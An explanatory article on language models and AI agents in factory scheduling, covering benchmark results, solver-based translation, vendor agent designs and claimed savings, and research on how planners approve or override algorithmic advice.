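GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, was far ahead of the others. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview came second with 29.5%, and nine of the 13 models were below 15%.

Single-mode project scheduling resembles planning a maintenance shutdown. Each activity has a fixed duration, has to wait for certain others to finish and uses part of a shared resource, such as a crew of ten. In the multi-mode version, the planner also chooses how to do each activity, for example with two people in six hours or four people in three. GPT-5.5 found feasible schedules for 57% of the single-mode problems with about 30 activities, 23% of those with 60, and 4% of those with 90 or 120. It did much better on job-shop problems, even though they had about twice as many constraints on average.

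A feasible schedule can be very bad. Running the workshop's jobs one at a time would break no rule, but it would take 21 hours instead of 13. The objective values of GPT-5.5's feasible schedules were on average 741% worse than the best known, but the median was only 10.5% worse, so most were reasonable and a few were terrible. In the hard single-mode problems, running one activity at a time in a permitted order would also have satisfied every rule. GPT-5.5 therefore failed 96% of them either because it attempted a shorter schedule and made a mistake, or because it got the required order of activities wrong.

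These scores go out of date quickly. GPT-5.4, from early March 2026, scored 3.7%, and GPT-5.5, from seven weeks later, scored 55.9%. Sharma and Sharma ran every model with its default settings and left testing longer reasoning to future work, so different defaults may account for part of that jump. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 have since replaced the models in the test. A plant that wants to know how well a current model writes schedules will have to try it on its own orders.

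### The same constraints in a different order

Planners rarely describe the same problem in the same words, so Sharma and Sharma also varied the text of the problems. They changed the order of the constraints, renamed the machines (a mill might become a film crew's editing suite) and paraphrased the sentences, but kept every number and rule the same.

On 470 problems, the three changes together cut GPT-5.5's share of feasible schedules from 84.0% to 61.5%. Nearly all the loss was in project scheduling, where the single-mode score fell from 82% to 20% and the multi-mode score from 89% to 53%. The job-shop score stayed at 98%, possibly because the job-shop texts keep all the steps of a job together, while the project texts spread the rules about which activity comes first over many sentences.

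Sharma and Sharma then tested each change alone. Because any rewording shifts results somewhat, they first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same kind of change at random. Shuffling the constraints changed the results of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, by more than this random variation. Renaming and paraphrasing mostly had no more effect than chance.

GPT-5.5 was not one of the five, but the measure could easily miss a problem. It is the median change in broken rules per scheduled item, which stays at zero as long as more than half of the schedules show no change, so a change that ruined one schedule in five would not show up.

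In a plant, the order in which a planner happens to type the constraints could decide whether the schedule works. A separate checking program would catch a schedule that breaks a rule, but the planner would still need another way to get a good schedule.

### Translating the request for a solver

The model can instead describe the problem and leave the search to a solver. One way is to have it write a complete program for the solver, which gives it many chances to make a programming error. Sharma and Sharma designed a narrower language for the purpose, called SDDL, which they describe in *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions*. It has only seven kinds of statement. Job C in the workshop would need three lines:

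```
task("cut C", machine="cutter", duration=1)
task("drill C", machine="drill", duration=4)
before("cut C", "drill C")
```

Further lines would state that each machine takes one job at a time and that the aim is a short makespan. Ordinary software converts these lines into a problem for the CP-SAT solver, but rejects the whole program if any line doesn't fit the grammar.

Sharma and Sharma compared the approaches on 300 job-shop and project problems. Each model had one attempt per problem. The table shows the share of schedules that were feasible.

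| Model | Writes the schedule | Writes solver code | Writes SDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% | 53.3% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7% | 56.7% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 51.7% | Not tested |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 23.7% | 21.7% | 55.3% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 1.3% | 7.0% | 28.3% |

Solver code helped ten of the 13 models in the main comparison, and it helped Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 greatly. With solver code, GPT-5.5 produced feasible schedules no more often, but they were much shorter. The feasible schedules it produced without solver code had a median makespan 37% above the best known, while the median with solver code matched the best known.

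The last two models in the table are small enough for a company to run on its own computers, which matters to a plant that doesn't want its order data to leave the site. With SDDL, Qwen came within two percentage points of GPT-5.5's best result. SDDL also reduced the share of cases in which Qwen's solver code crashed or otherwise failed to run from 63% to 16%.

A lower crash rate did not mean fewer wrong answers. With SDDL, about 29% of Qwen's runs ended without a solution or with a schedule that broke a rule of the original problem, compared with about 16% with solver code. For GPT-5.5's solver code the figure was about 42%, although only 5% of its runs failed outright. Letting a model read the error message and try again might repair many of the crashes, though Sharma and Sharma did not test this. It would not help when a program describes the wrong problem but runs without an error message.

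### A correct answer to the wrong problem

A solver can prove that a schedule is optimal for the problem it received, but it cannot check that problem against the planner's sentence. The workshop example shows what can go wrong when the sentence is translated into the problem. The table assumes that the solver always finds the optimal schedule.

| The planner's message | The formal problem | The solver's answer | The result |
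|---|---|---|---|
| "Cutter down until two" | The repair takes two hours | Keep B on the cutter and finish at hour 13 | The repair takes four hours and work ends at hour 15 |
| "B is urgent" | B must run first | Finish at hour 17 | Work ends at hour 17, four hours later than necessary |
| "Drilling A takes six hours" | Drilling A takes five hours | Finish at hour 12 | Work ends at hour 13 |
| "Cut every job, then drill it" | The rule is missing for B | Drill B first and finish at hour 12 | The drill operator finds that nobody has cut B |

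In the first row, if the repair takes two hours, waiting for the broken cutter is as good as moving B to the backup cutter, so a solver with any penalty for schedule changes will wait. Given the true repair time, it would have moved B.

The drill operator notices the missing rule within minutes, when they go to fetch B. People may never notice the misread "urgent", because the schedule breaks no rule and the work ends exactly when the software predicted. A planner could discover it only by asking what the schedule would look like without the extra condition.

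Sharma and Sharma could count such errors because they had the original data for every problem. With a planner's message, there is no original data to check the translation against. Two simple design choices reduce the risk. The software can take durations and operation sequences from the MES or ERP records, so that the model translates only what has changed. It can also show the planner the translated change in everyday terms before solving. Most planners would quickly spot the mistake in "Cutter unavailable from 10:00 to 12:00", but few would find it in a finished schedule with 200 start times.

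### Fast and slow repairs

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used one model for both approaches in *DScheLLM*. They trained a small Huawei language model on 20,000 examples of disrupted schedules, using a solver to help produce the correct answers. The examples had two to six jobs and machines and five kinds of event: a new job, a cancelled job, a changed processing time, a change of machine and a maintenance stop.

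In fast mode, the model receives the current schedule and one event, and writes the repaired schedule itself. Slow mode is for two or more events at once. The model goes through them one by one, rewrites the list of operations after each, then gives a solver the final list and the times when machines are unavailable.

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on variations of a classic problem with six jobs and six machines, using 30 cases for each mode. In fast mode, 22 of the 30 schedules were feasible and 14 were optimal. With so few cases, the true rate of feasible schedules could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 86%. Even at 86%, using the model would be hard to justify for a problem this small, because a solver can schedule 36 operations within seconds without breaking the rules.

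In slow mode, the solver could read the model's output in all 30 cases. That is a good result for the format, but readable output can still describe the wrong problem. For example, the solver could read "Cutter unavailable from hour 4 to hour 6" even if the cutter were unavailable at other hours.

The model can also choose the mode itself. It correctly chose fast mode for all 30 simple cases, but it chose slow mode for only 10 of the 30 complex ones. In the other 20, it would have written a schedule directly for a combination of events, although its fast-mode training covered only single events. A plant could make this choice without a language model, using a line of ordinary code that counts the events and sends every case with more than one to the solver, or it could simply send every case there.

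### Agents that look things up, simulate and propose

An agent does more of the work around the calculation, gathering the data, deciding which calculations to run and writing up the result. The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) described a reference design for such agents, called the Factory Operations Blueprint, in a November 2026 article for developers. Developers adapt the design to their own plant, and when the article came out they still had to apply for early access.

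The central part is a "factory manager agent". It is a language model inside a program that gives it tools, stores its memory between tasks and limits which data and software it can reach. It hands parts of the work to specialist agents. NVIDIA's example is a line that puts electronic components on circuit boards. A summary of the article, which NVIDIA's own language model wrote, outlines the steps:

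1. An optical inspection machine flags a board as possibly faulty.
2. An inspection agent examines the board again, using a model that interprets images.
3. A fleet agent sends a robot to carry the board to the rework station. NVIDIA demonstrated this agent with a robot simulator.
4. A root-cause agent analyses the line's data over time and produces a report with the evidence and a recommended correction.

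All of this can run on a computer inside the plant, so images and production records don't have to leave the factory network.

The best-known planning example is the Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, in southern Germany, which employs about 1,000 people and makes more than 1,000 different products a year. In January 2026 Siemens and NVIDIA named it the first of the "fully AI-driven" plants they intended to build. Rush orders are a particular problem there because the lines change over so often.

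Planners in Erlangen used to rely on experience to weigh capacity, material, delivery dates and production lines against each other. Siemens announced in October 2026 that an agent now supports them. When a new order arrives, the agent generates several production scenarios and shows the planners how each would affect a set of chosen measures. A digital twin of the whole plant then tests the proposals before anyone implements them. According to NVIDIA, the simulations account for costs, existing orders, supplies and the current set-up of the lines, and planners no longer have to query each system by hand. The simulations run through Intelligence Center X, a program for coordinating industrial AI that Siemens (2026) launched in June.

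At the pump-housing plant, such an agent would have to account for castings that are already reserved. Suppose a customer asks for 200 more housings by Friday. At the usual scrap rate, the plant needs 210 castings. The store holds 300, but 145 are reserved for the current order, which leaves 155. If the agent reads the stock record and misses the reservation, it will wrongly conclude that the plant has enough castings.

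Simulation does not catch this mistake if the twin starts from the same stock figure. Every scenario will show the mill finishing all 200 housings on time, even though the plant will run out of castings partway through the week. A twin can test whether a plan is consistent with the data, but somebody has to count the castings in the store to confirm that the stock figure is right.

The agent also determines which scenarios the planner can compare. If it tried only the orders A-B-C, A-C-B and B-C-A in the workshop, the simulation would correctly rank a 15-hour schedule first, but the planner would never see the 13-hour schedule. A solver's lower bound would show that a shorter schedule might exist, which a comparison of three simulations cannot show. An agent that calls a solver to generate its scenarios would avoid this weakness, provided that it translated the problem correctly.

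Errors also add up over many steps. If an agent gets each of five look-ups or calculations right 95% of the time, it gets all five right only 77% of the time, assuming that the errors are independent and nothing catches them. At 99% per step, the figure is 95%. Plants can give the agent fewer steps by using ordinary software for the fixed ones, such as subtracting reserved castings from the stock, and leaving the agent those that vary.

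### Savings that the companies report

All the published gains below come from companies that sell these systems or have adopted them.

| Company | Task of the agents | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, Erlangen | Planning for new and rush orders | Cost savings of up to 20% | What the system "can enable" |
| Foxconn | Finding causes of faults and advising plant staff | 80% improvement in the time to find a cause, 15% more labour productivity, 10% lower machine failure rates | Projection |
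| Pegatron | Coordinating robots, inspection and material transport | 15% lower cost of standby equipment | Estimate |
| Advantech | Controlling heating, cooling and lighting | 10% less energy | Projection |
| Customers of Intelligence Center X | Various | 95% less manual effort, 85% faster resolution of production issues | Results as Siemens reports them |

The figures for the Taiwanese manufacturers Foxconn, Pegatron and Advantech appeared in June 2026, when NVIDIA launched the blueprint and named them among its first users. Advantech had already installed its agent in its own factories, but its 10% figure was still a projection.

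The Erlangen figure has no stated baseline, and it is unclear which costs it covers. If the agent affects only overtime, changeovers and express deliveries, and these make up 5% of the plant's costs, a 20% saving would lower total costs by 1%, which would still be a respectable result. "Up to" also means the figure is the best case.

Even Siemens would find it hard to isolate the agent's effect. The company puts Erlangen's annual productivity gain at 7%, and the plant already uses more than 100 AI algorithms in production, logistics, inspection and maintenance, so comparing costs before and after the agent's introduction would mix its effect with these other influences. Siemens also has a commercial interest in the result, because Erlangen is a showroom with about 3,000 customer visits a year. A stronger test would randomly assign incoming rush orders to the agent or to planners working as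 before, then compare the costs of the two groups.

Pegatron expects to save money by coordinating its robots well enough to do without expensive standby equipment. As with a more heavily loaded machine, the plant would then have less to fall back on when the agent makes a mistake or stops.

### Where a person has to approve

NVIDIA lets developers define which of the agent's decisions an operator must review. The blueprint can produce a cautious system or a very independent one, and a buyer can't tell which from its name. In the circuit-board example, a needless trip to the rework station wastes a few minutes. The recommended correction carries more risk, because a wrong change to the line's settings could spoil every board that follows.

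As Siemens describes it, the Erlangen agent proposes plans and the planners see the options, which corresponds to Level 2 on the scale of authority. Whether the arrangement is Level 2 in practice depends on who releases the chosen plan to the lines and what happens if nobody responds, which the October announcement does not specify.

*AI Agents On the Machine Shop Floor* (Panchal, 2026), a trade-press article, divides work between agents and people according to who is responsible for the outcome. Agents may suggest schedule changes and explain delays, but the person in charge of the shop floor approves production priorities. Agents may draft a quotation, but a person approves the price and any commitment to the customer. Qualified staff decide whether to accept or reject parts. The company Groovy Web contributed the article, so it isn't independent advice, but the division is sensible. For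 the 200 extra housings, an agent could read every record and run any number of simulations, since neither changes anything on the shop floor. It would need approval to push back another customer's job or confirm Friday's delivery.

This kind of approval protects the plant only if the planner can see the assumptions behind the proposal. Suppose the agent offers three ways to deliver the 200 housings by Friday, with the cost and finishing time of each. If all three wrongly assume that 300 castings are free, even a careful comparison won't reveal the mistake. A line under the options that reads "Castings: 300 in store, 0 reserved" could help the planner catch it, because the planner knows that the current order is still running and would expect some castings to be reserved for it.

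## What planners and workers do with the advice

A planner choosing among an agent's three plans for the 200 extra housings can mistakenly approve a plan that treats reserved castings as free, or reject a sound plan because it looks odd and build a worse one by hand. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the usual term for the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. An override is any departure from the system's recommendation, whether or not it is a mistake.

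### Why an adherence rate hides both mistakes

The easiest figure to collect is the adherence rate, the share of recommendations that people follow. Suppose that on each of two shifts, a system makes 80 good recommendations and 20 bad ones.

| | Early shift | Late shift |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposals accepted | 78 | 62 |
| Good proposals rejected | 2 | 18 |
| Bad proposals accepted | 2 | 18 |
| Bad proposals rejected | 18 | 2 |
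| Adherence rate | 80% | 80% |
| Mistakes | 4 | 36 |

Accepting every proposal would have led to 20 mistakes. The early planner's review prevented most of them, while the late planner's review nearly doubled the number. If a manager had pressed both planners to reach 90% adherence, the early planner would have had to accept at least ten bad proposals.

Telling the two mistakes apart requires knowing which proposals were good. This is difficult in planning, because the plant runs only one schedule and nobody learns how the rejected one would have performed. It is easier in quality inspection, where an expert can look at the part again. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) used this advantage in a Siemens electronics factory, where a whole shift of workers judged 200 product images each, 9,600 judgements in all.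 Every worker saw an AI score from 0 (certainly defective) to 100 (certainly faultless). Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap marking where the AI suspected a defect.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faultless products passed and the share of defective ones caught. Workers who saw only the AI's score did worse than the AI alone, which reached 95.6%.

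Rejecting good advice probably caused most of that damage. If the AI was right about 190 of the 200 images, a worker shown only the score would reject about 12 correct predictions and accept one or two wrong ones. Workers did show automation bias, accepting about one wrong prediction in seven, but there were few wrong predictions to accept. Automation bias would matter more in a system that is wrong more often, or one whose errors do far more harm than its correct advice prevents.

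Workers in this experiment could check a prediction by looking at the product, which took about five seconds. Planners have no such quick check for a schedule, so the same rates may not hold for planning.

### What overrides gain and lose

Few researchers have studied planners in factories. In *Marrying math and mind*, Azani, Tan and colleagues (2025) searched for work on production planning published since 2000 and found 59,404 items, of which only 856 discussed the role of people. After screening those and following up citations, they kept 24 papers. Nine are conceptual, and only one reports a field experiment. Most measurements of overrides therefore come from shops, warehouses and laboratories.

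*Report on 'Bringing Algorithms to Practice'* (van Jaarsveld, Spiliotopoulou and Tan, 2024) describes a laboratory game at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Each of 150 participants planned the supply of phones and game computers to three markets. In every round they had six tokens to spend on components or finished products, and decided what to assemble and ship before they knew the demand. A learned policy, which had beaten about 50 people in an earlier trial, offered a complete plan that the player could apply with one click.

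Everyone played three games of ten rounds each, the first without the AI plan. One group never received it, and the others received it in the second game, the third or both. Players applied the plan unchanged in about half the rounds. The further they departed from it, the lower their scores, and they followed it more closely as they gained experience.

The tool helped only in the second game, when players had little practice. In the third, players with the tool scored no better than those without it. Van Jaarsveld and colleagues conclude that the tool benefits less experienced users, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Two groups played under identical conditions until the end of the second game, and only one of them scored significantly better than the group without the tool. The less experienced users were also people who had played a single ten-round game, not new employees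 in a planning office.

A game of this kind can measure how often people reject good advice, but it is less suited to measuring how often they follow bad advice. The software had all the relevant information, so players could add only their own reasoning. In a plant, the planner may have information the software lacks, such as a telephone call reporting that the foundry's lorry has broken down.

Researchers were able to measure the value of such knowledge in a field experiment at a US car parts retailer. The retailer's software flagged products that were selling too slowly to justify their shelf space, and its buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, the researchers let the buyers' overrides take effect in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The trial covered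 more than 30,000 products over 12 months.

In an experiment at a car-parts retailer, stores that honoured buyers' overrides of the software were 5.77% less profitable. For products new to the market, however, the buyers' choices earned over 23% more than the software's. A new part has no sales history, and car dealers handle most replacements during the warranty period, so the retailer sees little of the demand, but buyers heard about it from suppliers. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports that buyers did better than the software on growing products and worse on mature and declining ones. Overrides lowered profit overall because most car parts are mature or declining.

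The retailer could therefore gain by leaving new products to the buyers and the rest to the software, whereas a ban on overrides would have lost the 23%.

Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, examined 30 million daily forecasts from 2019 for individual products in individual shops of a large European retailer. Planners made large increases to the AI's forecasts more often than large cuts, but the increases were often inaccurate and the cuts were generally more accurate. Overall, the planners' changes did not improve accuracy.

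The research review in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) describes a similar pattern at a British pharmaceutical company, where large cuts to forecasts helped and increases, especially small ones, did harm on average. One plausible reason is that people cut a forecast when they have specific bad news but raise it out of optimism or fear of running out. If the planner at the pump-housing plant raises the weekly forecast from 400 castings to 450 "to be safe", the order-up-to level for a two-week lead time rises by 100, on top of the 140 castings of safety stock that the software already adds. The forecast becomes less accurate and the stock larger, although demand has not changed.

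People also override forecasts for reasons other than accuracy. Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025), in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, combined almost a million forecasting decisions at a Central European bakery chain with interviews. They found that bakers overruled the software deliberately, some because they had local and sensory information that the system lacked, and others because of craft motives that conflict with economic efficiency. Judged on accuracy alone, overrides based on craft motives would count as errors.

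Two studies of retailers conflict on whether human changes to forecasts help more when uncertainty is high or low. *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) reports a field experiment in which human changes added most to forecasts with long time horizons and low uncertainty, and least to forecasts with short horizons and high uncertainty. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which summarises a study of a large retailer's data, reports that managers improved forecasts when historical data were limited or uncertainty was high.

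The word "uncertain" may cover two different situations. When demand changes at random, a person can predict the next change no better than the software can, and people often see patterns in random movements. Demand is also uncertain after a competitor's factory closes, but then a person who knows about the closure has an advantage over the software. If this explanation is right, a planner should ask "What do I know that the data do not contain?" before changing a forecast, however unstable demand looks.

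Workers on the floor also depart from advice because it is hard to carry out. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examines packing in warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where software tells workers which box to use and in which order to pack the items. Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, which lengthened packing time. The paper distinguishes information deviations, in which the worker uses information the algorithm lacks to find a better solution, from complexity deviations, in which the worker cannot or does not want to carry out the instruction exactly.

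A setter at a milling machine may skip a recommended job because the castings have visible cracks that are missing from the system's data. The plant should then add the cracks to the data. A setter may also run two jobs out of order to avoid lifting a heavy fixture twice, in which case the plant should change the instruction or provide a hoist.

Evidence from factories suggests that employees change the software's plans mainly because it lacks information. *APEX* cites a manufacturing case, published by Eriksson and colleagues in 2022, where the planning system updated once a day but conditions changed within the day. Employees repeatedly overrode its plans. *Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions* (Heider, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a large manufacturer in Germany whose planners adjust the software's job sequence by hand every day. The program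 is simple and cannot handle all of the planners' tasks.

| Study | Where | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues | Electronics factory | Randomised experiment with inspectors |
| Eriksson and colleagues | Manufacturer | Case study |
| Heider and colleagues | Manufacturer | Questionnaire of 11 planners |
| Sun and colleagues | Warehouses | Randomised trial on real orders |
| Kesavan and Kushwaha | Car-parts retailer | Randomised trial over 12 months |
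| Revilla and colleagues | Retail | Field experiment |
| Khosrowabadi and colleagues | Retailer | Records of 30 million forecasts |
| Schmitt and colleagues | Bakery chain | Almost a million decisions, and interviews |
| Van Jaarsveld and colleagues | Laboratory | Game with 150 participants |

None of the three factory studies measured whether planners' changes to a schedule made it better or worse. The comparison at Domel comes closest. There, the planner's standing data predicted order durations better than the learning algorithm did. The results from shops may apply to purchasing, which involves similar decisions, but they are weak evidence about sequencing jobs on machines.

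### Why an approval step can fail

Many companies keep a person in charge because unsupervised software can make absurd mistakes. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention pricing algorithms that listed a textbook for $23 million and thousands of products for £0.01. The £0.01 prices cost many small vendors up to £100,000. Almost anyone would have stopped those prices, but mistakes in a factory schedule are seldom so obvious, and whoever approves the software's proposals has to catch the bad ones among many sound ones.

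The number of proposals alone can keep a planner from checking them properly. If the system sends 120 proposals in an eight-hour shift and the planner can spare an hour for them, each gets 30 seconds. That is enough time to spot a job assigned to a machine that cannot perform it, but checking whether the castings are free takes longer because the planner has to open the stock record and compare it with the reservations.

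Azani and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Jung and Seiter in which time pressure made people more willing to take an algorithm's suggestions because they had less confidence in their own choices. In a plant, adherence could therefore rise on the day of a breakdown, when the data are least reliable. A manager who looked only at the adherence rate might mistake the rise for growing trust.

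More information does not necessarily help. In another experiment that Azani and colleagues describe, suppliers frequently updated their lead times to avoid penalties for late delivery. Planners reacted to each update, and the chain of reactions led to overproduction and surplus stock.

Bad proposals may also be too rare to keep anyone alert. If one in 200 is bad and the planner sees 20 a day, a bad one arrives about every ten working days. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that people cannot monitor for such rare events. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little happens. Asking them to keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

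Bainbridge saw a problem with asking a person to monitor a computer that a company installed because it makes better decisions than people do. The person can't check each decision as fast as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if human judgement were good enough for that, the plant might not have needed the computer.

Better software can let more bad proposals through if planners check it less carefully. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals are bad and a careful planner catches 16, missing four. An improved system makes only ten bad proposals, but the planner now trusts it and catches only four, missing six. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, derive this kind of result from a mathematical model in which workers divide their effort among projects. If workers overrate the AI, they withdraw so much effort that a more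 capable AI can lower the joint result. If they underrate it, better AI still helps, but more slowly. The model shows that the effect is possible, but not how often it happens in a plant.

Planners can also distrust advice when they cannot see the reasons for it. The manufacturer that Heider and colleagues studied has a second program that repairs the schedule when a delivery will be late. Its CP-SAT solver finds the optimal schedule in an acceptable time, but planners were still sceptical because so many constraints interact that they could not see why the new schedule was the best. They also had good reason to doubt it, since the program's assumptions are based on incomplete databases and are sometimes wrong.

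Heider and colleagues gave a questionnaire to the company's whole team of 11 planners. Six would not trust a repaired schedule without further information, and eight would not trust a newly built one. None gave a plain yes when asked whether they would trust the AI to repair schedules well if it had done so in the past. Planners said that without explanations they would recheck every proposal, which would remove the time saving, or ignore the proposals altogether.

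Concerns about blame and image also affect whether people approve the AI's recommendations. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) points out that a worker who always follows the AI may look lazy, while one who rarely follows it may look resistant to new technology, so this concern could either increase or reduce use of the AI. A planner who overrides the system and delivers late has to explain a personal decision, while one who follows it can blame the system. Approval is then safer for the planner even when it is riskier for the plant. Planners can also face pressure to override. A sales manager can press the planner to move a favoured customer's job ahead of its place in the solver's schedule, and *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers' changes harmed performance when they gave in to this kind of pressure.

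Having planners approve the advice can also hide a bad system. Azani and colleagues cite a case study in which managers kept a poorly performing forecasting system because they could overwrite its suggestions. If a planner quietly corrects ten schedules a week, the plant runs well and nobody has a reason to fix the software. Its faults show up only in the time the planner spends on corrections, or when the planner leaves.

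### Does planning skill fade?

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants such as chemical works, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people to watch the process and take over when something goes wrong, and that both tasks need skills that watching does not maintain. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Classroom teaching cannot replace regular use, because people remember little of what they have not practised.

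An operator who takes over from a computer needs more skill than usual, because something unusual has happened, and needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over suddenly has not had that time. The first people to supervise an automated plant can draw on their years of manual control, but their successors will not have that experience.

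When a cutter fails, a planner who has spent three years approving schedules has to decide within minutes what to do. That planner might have to look up how long the backup cutter needs for job B (seven hours) and whether the drill has any slack (it has none), which a planner who built the schedules by hand would know.

The evidence that planners lose skill in this way is thin. Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced process operators brought a plant to a new setting smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshot it repeatedly. Those studies show that experience matters, but not how fast skill fades, and they concern controlling a chemical process by hand, which differs from sequencing jobs.

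The Tilburg game gives a little evidence against rapid loss of skill. One group used the AI plan in the second game and played the third without it. Their scores improved from the first game to the third about as much as those of players who never had the plan, so they had not detectably learned from it or suffered from relying on it. But the session lasted an hour and a half, and the concern is that skills will decline over years.

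Van Jaarsveld and colleagues also suggest that experience and the tool can substitute for each other in the game. This could benefit a plant, because a new planner with the tool might perform like an experienced one. It could also mean that new planners who always have the tool never gain the experience. No one has tested either possibility on professional planners, and none of the ten research questions that Azani and colleagues propose for the field covers loss of skill.

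Many planners still get plenty of practice, which is the strongest argument against the worry that they will lose their skills. Planners at the German manufacturer correct the software every day. Bainbridge accepted that frequent interventions keep people skilled, and concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in training. By that reasoning, the German planners' skills are safer now than they will be after their company replaces the program with a better one.

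Overriding good advice just to keep planners in practice would be expensive if the losses resemble those at the car-parts retailer. Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator, and noted that a very simple simulator is enough to teach basic behaviour. Planners could practise on last month's breakdowns in the plant's digital twin without affecting any order. Each exercise should cover general strategies, because planners cannot rehearse unforeseen faults.

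If each planner repaired five old schedules every quarter without the system, and an engineer compared the results with the solver's, the plant would see within a year or two whether its planners were losing skill.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

Azani and colleagues found that ease of use largely determines whether people accept a new system, and that its usefulness determines whether they keep using it. Planners can therefore accept an easy-to-use system at first even if it doesn't improve their decisions. In *Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning* (2025), experts gave average scores of more than eight out of ten, over 16 sessions, to software that assigns orders and workers to production lines. These scores show that the experts liked the software, but not whether they would have noticed a bad assignment.

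Azani and colleagues describe an experiment in which Goodwin tested ways to stop people from needlessly altering good statistical forecasts. Two methods worked. The software either asked whether the user wanted to change the forecast, with "no" as the default, or required a reason for each change. A default of "no" makes sense if the advice is usually good, but it would increase automation bias in a system that is often wrong. The reasons users give can also reveal constraints missing from the model. To guard against careless approval as well, the plant could ask the planner to confirm one important fact, such as the number of free castings, before releasing a plan.

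**Showing alternatives.** Seven of the 11 German planners wanted to see the three best schedules, while two wanted only the best one. Most wanted the information in tables, and nine wanted the explanation of how the software had searched to be no longer than a tooltip, the small box that appears beside the mouse pointer. Ducharlet, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Recommendation System-based Framework for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration in Industrial Timetabling Rescheduling*, built a system that offers alternatives for maintenance work. When a technician is absent or an urgent task arrives, it suggests several ways to repair the timetable and sends the person's choice back to the optimiser. They tested how fast and how well different methods solved nine problems based on a real case, but not what planners did with the options.

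Three alternatives help only if they differ in ways that matter. A solver's three best schedules may differ only in the order of two small jobs at the end of the day. They may also share the same false assumption, as in the example of the reserved castings. Only four of the 11 planners asked for the standard display to include the assumptions behind a solution, which suggests that a design based only on planners' requests would leave out the information most likely to reveal that mistake.

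**Explaining the advice.** The heatmaps in the Siemens factory reduced both kinds of mistake without slowing the workers down. In a parallel experiment by Senoner and colleagues, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-rays. Heatmaps made them more likely to follow correct predictions (82.1% with heatmaps, 72.4% without), but those with heatmaps overruled fewer of the wrong ones (50.8%, compared with 57.7% without). Explanations can therefore make people more likely to accept bad advice as well as good advice.

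In another experiment in the review by Azani and colleagues, people were less inclined to accept a forecast when they were shown how uncertain it was. The display helped if it made them more careful only with doubtful forecasts, but did harm if it made them distrust all forecasts equally. The acceptance rate alone does not show which happened.

**Asking for what the planner knows.** Planners can often contribute most by correcting the inputs and leaving the calculation to the software. Azani and colleagues cite research by Fransoo and Wiers, who proposed letting planners change a system's settings instead of its final plan, if they get the feedback they need to do so. In the workshop, a planner who knows that the drill operator must leave at hour 12 would do better to enter "drill unavailable from hour 12" and let the solver find the best schedule under that limit than to drag jobs around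 on the screen until they seem to fit. Kesavan and Kushwaha suggested a similar division of work to the car-parts retailer, with buyers choosing the products and the algorithm distributing them among the shops.

In Feddersen's own experiment, online participants adjusted sales forecasts based on real data from the US retailer Walmart, using one of three screens. The first showed only the forecast. The second also showed its parts, such as the trend, the weekly cycle and special events. The third let people change those parts. Seeing the parts reduced harmful changes, but editing them led to the most harmful changes. Participants were most satisfied with the screen that showed only the forecast.

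The participants were not professional planners and had no training, so planners might do better. Still, the results suggest asking people for facts they can observe, such as an absent operator or a cracked batch, rather than for the strength of a weekly cycle. Training can help people tell the two apart. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* recommends teaching planners to step in when they know of a special event, such as a supplier strike, that the system has no data on.

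Sun and colleagues changed Alibaba's packing software to predict which packages workers are likely to move to a larger box than prescribed, and to adjust the instructions for those packages in advance. In a large trial, the company randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. Among the packages the algorithm flagged, the share that workers switched to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The time saving is the more informative result, because workers have less reason to switch when the software already prescribes a larger box.

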